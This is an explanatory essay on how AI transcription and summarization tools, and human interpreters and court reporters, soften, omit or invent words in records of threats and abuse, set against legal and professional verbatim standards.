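# AI Summarization and Transcription of Evidence, Testimony and Harassment Reports

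## Why the exact words matter in a record of abuse

Police officers, courts, employers, hospitals and social services keep written records of what people tell them about threats and violence. People used to write nearly all of these records themselves, from memory, notes or tape, but software now does a growing share of the work. Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. A language model, an AI system trained on text, can then translate that text, shorten it or rewrite it as a formal statement. Some products combine these steps. The most prominent, Axon's Draft One, uses the audio from a police body camera to produce the first draft of an officer's report, as Stanley (2026) explains in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* for the American Civil Liberties Union. In *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, the Detroit television reporter Jones (2026) found that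 a small but growing number of the state's departments use AI in this way. Hospitals and social services use AI scribes, which turn the audio of a consultation or interview into a draft of the professional's notes.

People who describe abuse repeat swear words, slurs and threats, which software companies have good commercial reasons to keep out of ordinary products. The result can be softening, which is any change that makes a threat, slur or account of abuse read as milder than the original. AI transcription and summarization tools can also add violence that nobody described.

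### From speech to record

In an invented example, Lucía, an Ecuadorian living in an American city, calls the police about her neighbor, a Spaniard. An officer arrives with a body camera running, and Lucía repeats in Spanish what the neighbor told her that morning: "Si llamas a la policía, te mato, puta sudaca." This conditional threat roughly translates to "If you call the police I'll kill you, you fucking sudaca." *Puta* (literally "whore") is the swear word, and *sudaca* is a slur used in Spain for South Americans, with no real English equivalent.

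The camera file is the source recording, meaning the original audio, video or written complaint from which someone makes a record. Here is one way the sentence could get from that file into a record.

| Version | Text | Who works from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source recording | "Si llamas a la policía, te mato, puta sudaca." | Anyone who takes the time to play it |
| Transcript | "Si llamas a la policía, te mato, *** sudaca." | The translator, and the officer drafting the report |
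| Translation | "If you call the police I'll kill you, you South American." | The detective, and lawyers who read no Spanish |
| Summary | "Neighbor told her not to contact police and was verbally aggressive." | The supervisor, the prosecutor, the judge at a first hearing |

Nobody in this chain meant to change anything. The transcription tool's profanity filter was on by default, so it replaced the swearing with asterisks. The translation software dropped the asterisks and replaced the slur with a neutral word for the same people. The summary then reduced a death threat to a description of the neighbor's manner. A prosecutor who reads only the last row cannot know that anyone mentioned killing.

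Powerful people do read only the last row, or something like it. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who had to decide whether there was probable cause against a drunk-driving suspect. After learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the arrest report, the judge did not find probable cause and released the suspect.

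In England and Wales the path is longer. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) follow it from the witness interview to a formal statement, then to a police case summary, a charging decision, a plea or trial, and a sentence. They identify 15 police tasks early in that path that a language model could take over. Among other things, they worry about chaining, where one tool's output becomes the next tool's input and nobody can tell afterwards where an error came in. They base their analysis on how the tools and the courts work and give no rates, so the paper is a guide to what can happen but offers little evidence of how often.

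The camera recorded Lucía's account but not the neighbor's voice, so even a perfect transcript proves only what she said he said. A court still needs an accurate record of her account to test it properly.

A verbatim record keeps every word as spoken, as court reporters and interpreters have a professional duty to do. Clean verbatim drops fillers and false starts but keeps the speaker's wording, so it omits Lucía's "um" and keeps *puta*. Much softening leaves the content intact but changes the register, which is how vulgar or formal the language is. "He threatened to end my life" and "he said he'd fucking kill me" report the same threat, but they give different impressions of both the man and the witness.

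### Masking, omission, milder rewording and invention

Masking replaces a word judged profane with asterisks or deletes it. Readers who see asterisks know that a word was removed, but not whether it was a mild swear word or a racial slur. If the word is deleted, they can't tell that anything is missing.

Omission is the loss of material of any kind. Calder and colleagues give the example of a witness's profanity that drops out of a transcript, translation or summary because of a model's built-in safeguards. An omission can also be total, either because the model refuses to process what an officer gives it or because a content filter, which is a separate check, blocks the model's input or output by category, such as violence or hate. A refusal is a nuisance, but the officer can see it. When only some material is lost, the officer may not notice, because the slightly shorter and cleaner account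 looks complete.

Milder rewording replaces a threat with a weaker sentence, so "I'll kill you" becomes "he warned her." This is probably the hardest of the four to catch by reading, because the new sentence is fluent and roughly on topic. Calder and colleagues expect it in translation tools that rephrase offensive language, and add that a model's house style can remove the emotion from a victim's account even where the facts remain.

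Invention, usually called hallucination, is text in an AI output that has no basis in the source. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried out a tool called ADA for writing witness statements, and one of its drafts contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair." The witness had not described the woman at all. A tired witness could easily sign a statement containing such a bland sentence.

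Attributing someone's words to the wrong speaker does similar damage. Researchers at Northeastern University found that AI transcripts of body-camera footage often misidentify speakers, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026). Suppose the neighbor is standing in the hallway while Lucía talks, and the software attributes her sentence to him. The transcript might then show him threatening her in front of a police officer. If he shouts a threat and the software attributes it to her, she could become the suspect.

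The standard measure of transcription accuracy does not separate any of this. Word error rate is the number of words substituted, deleted and inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Lucía's quotation has nine words, so a transcript that loses one of them has an error rate of about 11%. Losing the preposition *a* leaves the meaning intact, but it counts as the same error rate as losing *mato*, "I kill".

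### Errors in both directions

An invented threat can harm an accused person as much as a missing one can harm a complainant. Calder and colleagues point out that added content can make a weak case look strong, leading prosecutors to charge someone they shouldn't have. It can also harm the complainant by causing a strong case to fail. If the defense finds a sentence in the statement that the witness never said, the lawyer will ask the witness about it in court, and everything else the witness says will become less believable.

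AI tools can exaggerate an account as well as soften it, as an English case from September 2026 shows. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to offenses that included causing grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that a police officer uploaded the victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", written to reach the higher harm category for sentencing. The prosecution relied on the result. The sentencing judge recognized the exaggeration and used only two facts that the victim had given in interview: Gibson wore a balaclava, and she feared he meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal therefore left the 44-month sentence unchanged on this ground, but called the officer's conduct "deplorable". The fault was the officer's,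 since the software did what it was asked to do.

A single wrong word in a transcript can change its legal effect. In *U.S. v. Smith*, a child exploitation case in Michigan, the government supplied an AI-generated transcript of a police interview in which the defendant appeared to say "But I need to have an attorney here." If he had said that, the detectives would arguably have had to stop the interview. Judge Terrence Berg played the audio and found that Smith had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?", as eDiscovery Today's *AI Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026) reports. A suspect must ask for a lawyer in "clear, unambiguous, and unequivocal" terms before police have to end an interrogation. The question did not meet that test, so Berg refused to suppress the interview. The transcription error would have helped the accused. In *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant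 His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, Patrice (2026) calls the legal test a bigger scandal than the transcript. That may well be right, but the difference between "but" and "do" matters as long as courts apply such a test.

### What a prosecutor has to prove about a threat

In a threats case, the words can be the whole crime. One California prosecution rested on two words spoken over the telephone, "You're dead." A clumsy paraphrase of what a robber shouted may not matter much, because a robbery case also has other evidence, such as a missing wallet.

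In the United States, the First Amendment protects a great deal of vicious speech, but not "true threats". The Free Speech Center's *Virginia v. Black* gives the Supreme Court's 2003 definition, under which the speaker must seriously mean to convey "an intent to commit an act of unlawful violence" against a particular person or group. So a prosecutor needs both an act and a target, and "Te mato" contains both.

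*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) added a requirement about the speaker's state of mind. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician who never answered. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. A jury convicted him of stalking, and he received four and a half years in prison. Howe explains in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* that the Supreme Court threw out the conviction 7–2 because the state courts had applied the wrong test.

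Under Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, a statement is a threat because of what it conveys to the person who receives it, but the state may punish the speaker only if he or she was at least reckless. The Free Speech Center's *Counterman v. Colorado* quotes the ruling as requiring that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would see the messages as threatening violence. The majority accepted that this requirement would make some real threats harder to prosecute because it did not want to scare people out of lawful speech, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*.

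Softening the words damages the evidence on both questions. The exact words matter for the recipient's side and also for the speaker's, because a prosecutor has to argue what the defendant was thinking from what he wrote, to whom, how often, and after what response. One of Counterman's messages was "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." Chief Justice John Roberts read it aloud at the hearing and joked that he couldn't promise he had never said it himself. On its own, it does sound like a parent's advice. It reads differently among hundreds of messages from a stranger whom the recipient keeps blocking, including one that says "Die." A record that describes them all only as "unwanted messages" leaves out what they said and how many there were.

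Small changes do the most harm when they alter a condition. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), an 18-year-old at a rally in Washington had said he would refuse the draft, and that if the Army ever made him carry a rifle, "the first man I want to get in my sights" was President Lyndon Johnson. He and the crowd laughed. A jury convicted him of threatening the President, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, citing the setting, the "if" and the listeners' reaction. Lower courts still use these as the "Watts factors", according to the Free Speech Center. A summary that read "subject stated he would shoot the President" would leave out everything that cleared him.

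Lucía's neighbor also said "if", but that probably would not be a defense. An older California decision, *Brown*, held that a gunman who threatened to kill people if they called the police fell outside the state's criminal threats law because his threat was conditional. California's Supreme Court later rejected that reasoning in *People v. Bolin* (1998), as a California Court of Appeal (2015) opinion recounts: a threat that depends on something very likely to happen can still convey a serious purpose and an immediate danger. Frightened people are likely to call the police. The neighbor's condition also shows that he wanted to keep her from reporting him, and trying to do that can be an offense in itself. The slur may be evidence of motive, which matters where the law punishes ethnic hostility more heavily.

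The summary "He was verbally aggressive" does not contain the answers to these questions. It leaves out the act, the target and any condition he attached, so a reader cannot judge whether that condition was a joke or a trap. It could describe a death threat or a loud argument about parking that the First Amendment protects. It is also a judgment about his words, and if software made that judgment, a defense lawyer cannot cross-examine its author. Harassment law and clinical risk assessment involve different questions, but they also depend on what the person actually said.

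### When a working aid becomes the record

A rough transcript can still be useful as a working aid, which is something that helps a person find their way around a source, such as a searchable transcript, a page of notes or a draft. An official record is the account on which an institution bases its decisions. The transcript in *Smith* was openly a working aid, and no court reporter had checked it. Judge Berg wrote in a footnote that the government had provided it "for convenience in following the audio recording", and it did no harm because he relied on the recording itself.

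That takes time, which the transcript is meant to save. An aid becomes the record mostly because the next person to read it has forty other files to read and no reason to doubt it. It can also become the record when a witness signs it. English police officers properly write statements for witnesses, and Dolan and Hill describe the safeguard, which is that the witness reads the statement, or hears it read, and adopts it as true. But Lucía, listening to a tidy version of her own story, may fill in missing words from memory without noticing that they aren't on the page.

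Lawyers can also use a draft as evidence. In England, the police may have to list earlier versions of a statement among the unused material in a case. Calder and colleagues warn that a sentence the software made up and the officer deleted can therefore appear to prove that the witness changed her story. Companies have noticed the same danger in their own meetings, and corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before discussion starts, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

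If no recording exists, the written version is the only record of what was said. Courts have long distrusted secondhand versions of a defendant's words. The California Supreme Court's *People v. Diaz* concerns a standard instruction that tells jurors to "consider with caution" any unrecorded statement that tends to show guilt. But that instruction helps only when there is a jury, and most cases never reach trial. In England and Wales, 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea, according to government figures that Calder and colleagues cite. After a guilty plea, no witness gives evidence, and the court may sentence based on the police case summary. If the summary omits a threat or adds one, the sentence can be too light or too heavy for what the defendant did, and the same summary can be used in later decisions about prison category and parole.

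## What verbatim rules ask of court reporters and interpreters

Long before AI, courts had to decide how to handle testimony from witnesses who swear, mumble or speak another language. They split the work between court reporters, who take down what people say, and interpreters, who repeat it in another language. If Lucía's case came to trial, the reporter would take down only the interpreter's English. If the interpreter softened a word, the original would be missing from the official transcript, and an appeal judge would have no reason to suspect the change.

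### The reporter's duty

Section 753 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* requires US federal courts to record every session "verbatim", by shorthand, machine, sound recording "or any other method" that the judge and the judiciary's regulations allow. The reporter attaches a certificate to each transcript, and under the same section the certified transcript is "prima facie a correct statement" of the testimony, meaning that courts take it as correct until someone shows otherwise. A federal court pointed out in *United States v. Carter* that this wording leaves the transcript open to correction. The clerk keeps the original notes, which the U.S. Code lets anyone inspect free of charge.

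A verbatim transcript includes any swearing. The Michigan State Court Administrative Office's *Top Ten Things Judges and Attorneys Can Do for Accurate Transcript Production* (2023) includes this advice: "If you don't want it in the transcript, don't say it."

Transcription companies have more detailed instructions. Filevine produces transcripts of depositions, which are sworn testimony that lawyers take outside court. Its *Full Verbatim Transcription* includes an example sentence in which "<expletive>" is marked wrong and "fucking" is marked right. The wrong version is much like the output of an AI tool with masking switched on. Transcribers also may not paraphrase, correct anyone's grammar or add a note that the speaker sounded angry. The summary's description of Lucía's neighbor as "verbally aggressive" would break the rules against paraphrasing and against noting that a speaker sounded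 angry.

When a word is unclear, a reporter in the room can ask the speaker to repeat it, but someone working from a recording has to mark the gap. Under one company's house style, Atomic Scribe's *What should I leave out of an "edited verbatim" transcript?*, transcribers write "inaudible" and the time in the recording whenever they are less than 95% sure of a word. If they are at least 85% sure, they can add what it sounds like. Nobody can measure their own certainty that finely, and a court is not bound by one company's thresholds, but the time stamp lets a reader go straight to that moment and listen.

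### The interpreter's duty

Interpreters have a harder job because they replace all of the original words. The basic American text is Hewitt's *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, written for state courts. It requires interpreters to give a complete and accurate version "without altering, omitting, or adding anything", to keep the speaker's register, and to interpret every statement, even if it seems "obscene, rambling, or incoherent". The federal standards, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* reproduces, also require interpreters to preserve the level of language.

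The Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021) requires an interpreter to use the most accurate form of a word "in spite of a possible vulgar meaning". The interpreter "is not to tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements", which are things people buy AI writing tools to do. The instructions to interpreters in the California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025) specifically cover "slang, vulgarisms, and epithets".

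Professional associations have adopted similar standards. Interpreters across the United States use the *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities* of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT) as a model. Commenting on its rules in *Time for a Paradigm Shift, Part III*, Korp Edwards (2012) calls an interpretation accurate if it "matches every unit of meaning" in what the interpreter heard.

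The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) has the clearest rule about softening. Under its code, interpreters "do not soften, strengthen or alter the messages being conveyed" (AUSIT, 2012). The rule appears under impartiality, although the code has a separate heading for accuracy. That placement seems right to me, because softening a threat helps the person who made it, and sharpening it helps the other side. AUSIT began reviewing the code in August 2025 and has not announced a date for the new version, according to its *For Students, Educators & Researchers*.

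Court interpreters generally may not summarize either. The U.S. Courts' interpreter manual calls summary interpretation unacceptable in legal proceedings, because the interpreter would be deciding which parts of the testimony matter most. By that standard, nobody could offer the one-line summary of Lucía's account to a court as her testimony.

But the duty covers only the words the interpreter receives. Interpreters often read an English document aloud in another language, which they call sight translation. Pennsylvania Courts (2026) list police reports among the documents typically translated this way and ask interpreters to take particular care to keep the register of the original. If the report has already reduced the death threat to "verbally aggressive", an interpreter who follows the rules will read Lucía an equally mild phrase in Spanish.

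### When a literal translation is unfaithful

Unlike a court reporter, an interpreter cannot work word for word. Interpreters aim for what linguists call pragmatic equivalence, which means the translation should have the same effect on its listener as the original had on the original listener. Under the *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice*, the listener should respond "as if he or she had heard it in the original". The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics Commentary* (2020) likewise calls for "the same emotional impact on the audience", and gives the example of "blind as a bat", which a good translator replaces with an idiom of similar meaning and force.

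The neighbor's threat shows how much judgment this takes. Word for word, "Si llamas a la policía, te mato, puta sudaca" is "If you call to the police, you I kill, whore sudaca," which a juror might find funny. Spanish speakers often use the present tense for something they are about to do, so *te mato* is an ordinary and frightening way to threaten someone. The interpreter has to change the tense and word order and say "I'll kill you" to keep the threat as serious in English.

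*Puta* is harder to translate. In front of another insult it mostly adds force, so "fucking" is a good match. But its literal meaning is sexual, and the neighbor would have used the masculine *puto* to Lucía's brother. No common English swear word adds the same force and also carries that gendered sexual meaning. Under the California guide, interpreters should keep an ambiguity where they can, and request clarification if it prevents them from interpreting. An interpreter could reasonably choose "fucking" here, but would have to defend the choice if a lawyer argued that the insult was sexual.

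If a word belongs to one culture and has no translation, as with *sudaca*, the California guide has the interpreter leave it in the original language and spell it for the court reporter. The judge or a lawyer can then ask what it means. Under Iowa's court rules (Iowa Legislature, 2024), the interpreter asks permission to explain the problem and then offers the most accurate version possible. Either way, the jury learns that the neighbor used a particular word, whereas translating it as "South American" would hide the slur.

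The result, "If you call the police I'll kill you, you fucking *sudaca*," is a much more accurate account of what the neighbor did than the word-for-word version.

A literal translation can also make an event sound worse. In *On Verbatim*, Estrada (2026), a federally certified interpreter, describes a capital murder trial in which a prosecution witness was asked how the victim was found. The witness said "Estaba agonizando," which the interpreter translated as "she was agonizing." After consulting a stand-by interpreter, the interpreter corrected the record to "she was dying." The mistranslation implied a tortured death, which the Spanish verb does not, and Estrada points out that this might have added an aggravating element to the killing.

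### More latitude in hospitals

On paper, health interpreters have much the same duty. The 2005 *National Standards of Practice* from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) require interpreters to keep the speaker's register, style and tone, and to repeat everything, "even if it seems redundant, irrelevant, or rude."

Some interpreters allow themselves more freedom in practice. Judy and Dagmar Jenner, both professional interpreters, write in Translation Times' *Interpreting Profanity in Court* (2017) that however offensive the language in court is, "you interpret it". A medical interpreter replied that they had left out one or two uses of *pinche*, a Mexican swear word, to stop an argument between a belligerent patient and an agitated doctor from escalating. The Jenners thought this sounded wise and agreed that medical interpreters have some room to do such things because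 the aim is to keep the two people communicating.

NCIHC is revising its code, and the draft leans toward judgment over fixed rules. In its *Introduction to the Revised Code*, NCIHC describes the code as "not a list of rigid rules to be blindly obeyed" and asks interpreters to consider which action will lead to the best outcome. Accuracy and completeness still come first among the code's principles. NCIHC's *Supplements* also bar interpreters from omitting or distorting a message because they find it offensive or uncomfortable. But the interpreter in the story wasn't offended, so it is unclear whether the draft would allow the omission.

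I don't think the example of a patient swearing at a doctor justifies softening a record. The doctor can treat her without hearing every word of an argument. But if she repeats what her husband shouted at her, she is giving an account of abuse, which the doctor may write in her notes. An interpreter can tell these situations apart, while a filter that matches words against a list will mask the same word in both.

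### The edits that the rules allow

Human transcripts aren't perfectly verbatim either. Since February 2026, under Filevine's *Clean Verbatim* (2026), the company's transcribers have used clean verbatim for everyone at a deposition except the witness, whose speech they still transcribe in full verbatim. This distinction is sensible because only the witness's "um" might be evidence.

Even clean verbatim requires care about which words to drop. birdlab (2020), a project on Virginia Commonwealth University's website, has transcribers drop stutters, fillers and most false starts but keep repetition that adds emphasis, as in "No, no, no." Its list of possible fillers includes "I think", "kind of" and "sort of", with a warning to consider the context. In a threats case, if Lucía says "I think he said he'd kill me" and a transcriber removes "I think", the transcript makes her sound certain.

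Court interpreters have to keep more of this material than a clean verbatim transcript does. The California guide requires them to include false starts, fragments and fillers, and Estrada explains that these affect how credible the speaker sounds. Interpreters also try to convey tone, which a transcript loses. When a witness says "yeah" insolently, the jury can hear the insolence through the interpreter, but the transcript shows only an informal yes.

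Interpreters may change grammar, word order and idioms when the other language requires it. They may also leave things out in a few situations, but not on their own initiative. In Indiana, an interpreter can summarize part of the proceedings, such as a private conference at the judge's bench, only if the court instructs them to. In California civil cases, a lawyer sometimes asks the interpreter not to interpret objections. The California guide includes a statement for the interpreter to make on the record, with a blank for the lawyer's name, so that anyone who later reads the transcript can see that something was left out and who requested the omission.

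None of these excuses applies to softening a threat. English has plenty of swear words, so the language doesn't force the interpreter to choose a mild one. The strong word also shows the speaker's hostility, which a filler usually doesn't. Deciding how serious the threat was is the court's job, and an interpreter who turns "I'll kill you" into "he was hostile" has decided part of that for the jury. Indiana's interpreters must pass on even an answer that doesn't address the question, leaving the judge and lawyers to argue about whether it is admissible.

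### The dispute over the neutral conduit

Many interpreters and scholars disagree with the U.S. Courts manual's description of the interpreter as an "impartial conduit", which implies that testimony is unchanged when it is interpreted into English.

The same manual contains some of the evidence against treating interpreters as conduits. It describes research by the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson on real and simulated court proceedings, which found that interpreters influenced jurors' impressions of witnesses. They did this partly by changing how polite, formal or hesitant the testimony sounded, often without realizing it. In an essay that Estrada quotes, the interpreter Holly Mikkelson calls verbatim interpretation "an oxymoron" and sees an "inherent conflict" between the word-for-word version that lawyers expect and the translation of meaning that interpreters provide.

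Maurizio Viezzi of the University of Trieste makes a related criticism in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, where he writes that the codes' rules about accuracy look sound at first but are "inherently fuzzy". In the worked example, two good interpreters could disagree about *puta* and both claim to have followed the rule. *Rewriting the AUSIT Code of Ethics* reports that interpreters argued at length about their role and autonomy while rewriting the Australian code. NCIHC's draft moves further from the idea of the interpreter as a pipe. It treats health interpreting as a "practice profession", like nursing or teaching, and NCIHC's *Principles and Standards* include advocacy when an interpreter perceives a danger of harm or injustice.

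I think the critics are right that an interpreter is not simply a pipe for words. But most of their argument is against literal translation, and interpreters need freedom with the wording to keep the meaning and force of what someone said. That freedom doesn't justify making a threat milder. If anything, it makes interpreters more responsible for softening, because they chose the word. The disagreement over whether interpreters should act as advocates is more serious, but the courts have largely settled it for their own interpreters. Hewitt's code limits them to interpreting and translating, and bars them from giving personal opinions or legal advice.

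Language models also select among possible words, so they aren't conduits either, and it would be a mistake to treat their output as neutral because no person chose the words.

### Oaths, names and admissions of doubt

No rule can settle every choice of word, so courts also rely on knowing who made the choice. Before starting work, an Indiana interpreter swears, or affirms under the penalties of perjury, that he or she will "justly, truly, and impartially interpret" the questions and answers. In California, an interpreter must either have an oath on file with the court or take it at the start of the assignment.

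Federal court reporters also certify the record, and their signature has value because they have listened to the recording. vLex's *Certificate of Official Court Reporter* reproduces a form on which the reporter certifies that they played back the sound recording, that it is a true record of the proceedings and clear enough to transcribe, and that the original is with the clerk.

Certification also requires passing an examination, but the federal courts have developed certification programs only for Spanish, Navajo and Haitian Creole, according to the U.S. Courts' *Interpreter Categories*. If a witness speaks Vietnamese, the court has to check the interpreter's skills in some other way. Certified interpreters make mistakes too, and research on real hearings has found that some soften testimony despite their oath.

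The rules therefore cover doubts and mistakes. Under Hewitt's code, interpreters who have any doubt that they can do a job competently must tell the court immediately. The California guide's advice on unfamiliar terms begins "Never guess". Interpreters who notice their own mistake must correct it on the record. In Indiana, if someone else alleges a mistake, the judge first decides, out of the jury's hearing, whether it is serious enough to matter. The judge then takes evidence from both lawyers, the interpreter and any other experts, decides on the correct translation and amends the record if necessary.

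An AI tool cannot take an oath or answer for its wording in court. Its developer may have tested it thoroughly, but that is different from a person certifying that a particular record is correct. A tool could mark words it may have gotten wrong, but it has no professional duty to do so, and an unmarked guess looks the same on the page as a word that was clearly audible.

Section 753 requires a reporter or another designated individual to certify the transcript, but its wording does not require a person to type it. "Any other method" could cover software, if the regulations and the judge allowed it. A police department could copy that arrangement by having someone compare the AI transcript with the source recording and sign it. A signature from an officer who only skimmed the draft would not show that the transcript matches the recording.

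## How interpreters, transcribers and note-takers have changed testimony

AI tools should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, who also often change testimony, sometimes on purpose. An interpreter normally speaks in the first person, so anyone interpreting for Lucía has to tell a police officer, "If you call the police I'll kill you, you fucking *sudaca*." *Interpreting profanity in police interviews* (Hale, Martschuk et al., 2020) explains that many interpreters tone down or omit such language, although their codes forbid it. Some want to protect the people listening, and others want to save face because they have to say the vulgar words themselves.

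Hale and colleagues ran a simulated police interview in which interpreters working in Arabic, Mandarin or Spanish had to put a suspect's offensive language into English. In all three languages, the experienced and qualified interpreters came closest to giving the English listener the effect of the original. The study doesn't show whether training or years of practice made the difference. A simulation is also easier than a real interview, because nobody's liberty depends on it and the interpreter knows that researchers are listening.

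*Interpreting in interrogations and in court* (Delahunty, 2019) cites research in which interpreters' word choices changed how guilty a suspect appeared. Police interviewers rate working through an interpreter as "high risk", partly because of inaccuracies and partly because they lose control of the conversation.

Interpreters who feel no embarrassment can still soften an insult if they don't know how strong it is. Gomez-Bedoya, Hijazo-Gascon and Filipovic (2024), in *Interpreting swearwords in police interviews and perceived offensiveness of insults*, had 36 English–Spanish interpreting students translate 30 insults in three different contexts, then asked 204 British and 178 Spanish native speakers to rate how offensive each insult was. The ratings varied between the two languages, so an interpreter who picks the obvious equivalent may choose a milder or harsher word than the speaker used.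 The officer may then misjudge how serious the offense was. Gomez-Bedoya and colleagues want legal interpreters to study insults as part of their training, which follows from the duty to preserve them. The interpreters in the study were students, so working interpreters may do better.

### Two interviews and a second interpreter

Transcripts of interpreted police interviews in California include both languages, which lets a second interpreter check the first one's work. Hijazo-Gascón, in *Translating accurately or sounding natural?*, used this to study two real interviews with Spanish-speaking suspects. The transcripts ran to more than 57,000 words, and the two interpreters' versions differed in about 70 places. These are some of them:

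| Suspect's words | Interpreter in the room | Second interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| "estaban las manos llenas de sangre" | "she was bleeding" | "my hands were covered in blood" |
| "como que se estaba desmayando" | "she was kind of dizzy" | "like she was fainting" |
| "fue cuando le di yo" | "that is when he hit her" | "that is when I hit her" |
| "la llevaba de aquí" | "I was dragging her" | "I was holding her" |
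| "se me cayó en la grada" | "she fell on the stairs" | "I dropped her on the steps" |

The first two changes make the event sound less serious, and the first also leaves out the blood on the suspect's hands. In the third, the interpreter referred to the suspect as "he" instead of speaking as him. Everyone in the room would have understood, but someone reading only the English might think the suspect was talking about another man. "Dragging" makes the suspect sound worse, because the Spanish verb doesn't indicate how he moved her.

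The Spanish phrase in the last row, *se me cayó*, has no good English translation. It means something like "it happened to me that she fell," which presents the fall as an accident but keeps the speaker involved. "She fell" leaves him out, while "I dropped her" makes the fall his act without saying whether he meant it. Hijazo-Gascón considers neither adequate. Changes in who did something and how deliberately were the largest group, with 12 cases.

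Six of the differences made the suspect's words less intense and five made them more intense. In another five, the interpreter replaced a euphemism with blunter words, turning "we did what we were going to do" into "they had sex." The interpreter also tended to leave out what the suspect felt, such as "I was frightened," which could make a frightened man seem cold. Two interviews are too few to establish how common these changes are, but they show that an interpreter's errors can both soften and intensify a speaker's words within one conversation.

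Some of the errors also affected the questioning. One suspect explained that he had used a hose, but the interpreter told the officers only that he had washed with water. The officers kept asking a question he had already answered, and he may have seemed evasive to them.

The second interpreter was sometimes wrong too. When a suspect said he had been worried about his uncle turning up, the first interpreter's "my uncle might get there" was closer to the Spanish than the second's correction, "my uncle could have arrived." Readers can see this only because the transcript includes the Spanish. In Britain, transcripts of interpreted interviews are not bilingual, so readers cannot check the interpretation against the original.

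### Court reporters and African American English

A court reporter can misunderstand a witness even when they speak the same language. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested working court reporters in Philadelphia on African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. To be certified, reporters must reach 95% or 98% accuracy, depending on the organization, but the certification tests don't measure accuracy on nonstandard dialects.

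Jones and Kalbfeld describe the experiment in a shorter account, also called *Testifying While Black*. The 27 participants made up a third of the city's official court reporters. Nine speakers of the dialect recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice and then had ten seconds of silence to finish transcribing it. They also had to paraphrase it in "classroom English", which is not part of their job. All of them found the sound quality better than they were used to in court.

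The court reporters transcribed 82.9% of the words correctly but only 59.5% of the sentences, and none of them reached 95% on either measure. In 31% of the sentences, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened. One speaker said "he don't be in that neighborhood," meaning that he isn't usually there, and a reporter wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood." In a criminal case, that error could make a denial about one man's whereabouts read as the speaker's own plan to be there with others.

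Some of the reporters were reluctant to write the n-word and replaced it with something else, which is directly relevant to masking. Speakers of African American English can put "a" in front of that word and use it to mean "I". One of the test sentences used it this way to say "I got home a long time ago," and a reporter wrote "He got home." The reporter probably thought the word was an insult that could safely be removed, but it was the subject of the sentence. If the speaker had been giving an alibi, the transcript would have attributed it to someone else.

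People can misunderstand testimony even when the transcript is correct. The reporters paraphrased at most a third of the sentences correctly, and sometimes misunderstood sentences they had transcribed perfectly. Judges can misunderstand testimony too. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal about whether "he finna shoot me" was admissible as an excited utterance, a statement a person blurts out during a shocking event. A judge argued that the tense couldn't be determined because the sentence had no form of "to be". Speakers of the dialect, however, can drop "is" but not "was", so the sentence can only mean "he is about to shoot me."

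Court reporters objected to the study. The JCR, a magazine for the profession, pointed out that reporters in court can deal with misunderstandings in ways the experiment didn't allow, such as by using live displays of the transcript. The criticism is fair, and a real witness also gives a reporter more context than one isolated sentence. But the participants heard every sentence twice and very clearly, which rarely happens in a courtroom. Jones and Kalbfeld add that courts officially encourage reporters to ask when they are unsure, but strongly discourage it in practice. The researchers oppose bringing in translators for speakers of the dialect and would rather add the dialect to the certification test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

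The idea for the study came from George Zimmerman's 2013 murder trial for shooting Trayvon Martin. Martin's friend Rachel Jeantel had been on the phone to him for all but the last minutes of his encounter with Zimmerman. At the trial, a lawyer made her look unreliable by claiming that she had earlier said something different in a deposition. Jones later listened to the tape and concluded that she had never said it and that the transcript was wrong. The linguists John Rickford and Sharese King had reached the same conclusion. Jeantel testified for nearly six hours, but the jury disregarded her evidence in its deliberations, as King and Rickford recount in *Language on Trial* (2023). The transcript error doesn't fully explain this, since a juror told CNN's Anderson Cooper that Jeantel seemed to feel inadequate because of "her education and her communication skills".

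Transcribers also hear what they expect to hear. *Tapes, transcripts and trials* (Haworth, 2018) repeats two English examples from the linguists Malcolm Coulthard and Alison Johnson. A murder suspect with a strong West Indian accent told police that he got on a train and then "show[ed] a man ticket". The transcriber wrote "shot a man to kill". In a secret recording of a man later accused of making ecstasy, a police transcriber heard "hallucinogenic" where the man had said "German". Both errors fit the crime the police were investigating, and neither transcriber can have doubted the word enough to mark it.

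### What investigators leave out of their notes

Someone taking notes by hand can't keep up with speech, so they have to choose what to write down. *Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes of Their Forensic Interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000) compared investigators' supposedly verbatim notes with audiotapes of 20 interviews with alleged victims of child abuse in Israel. The notes left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what the interviewers said.

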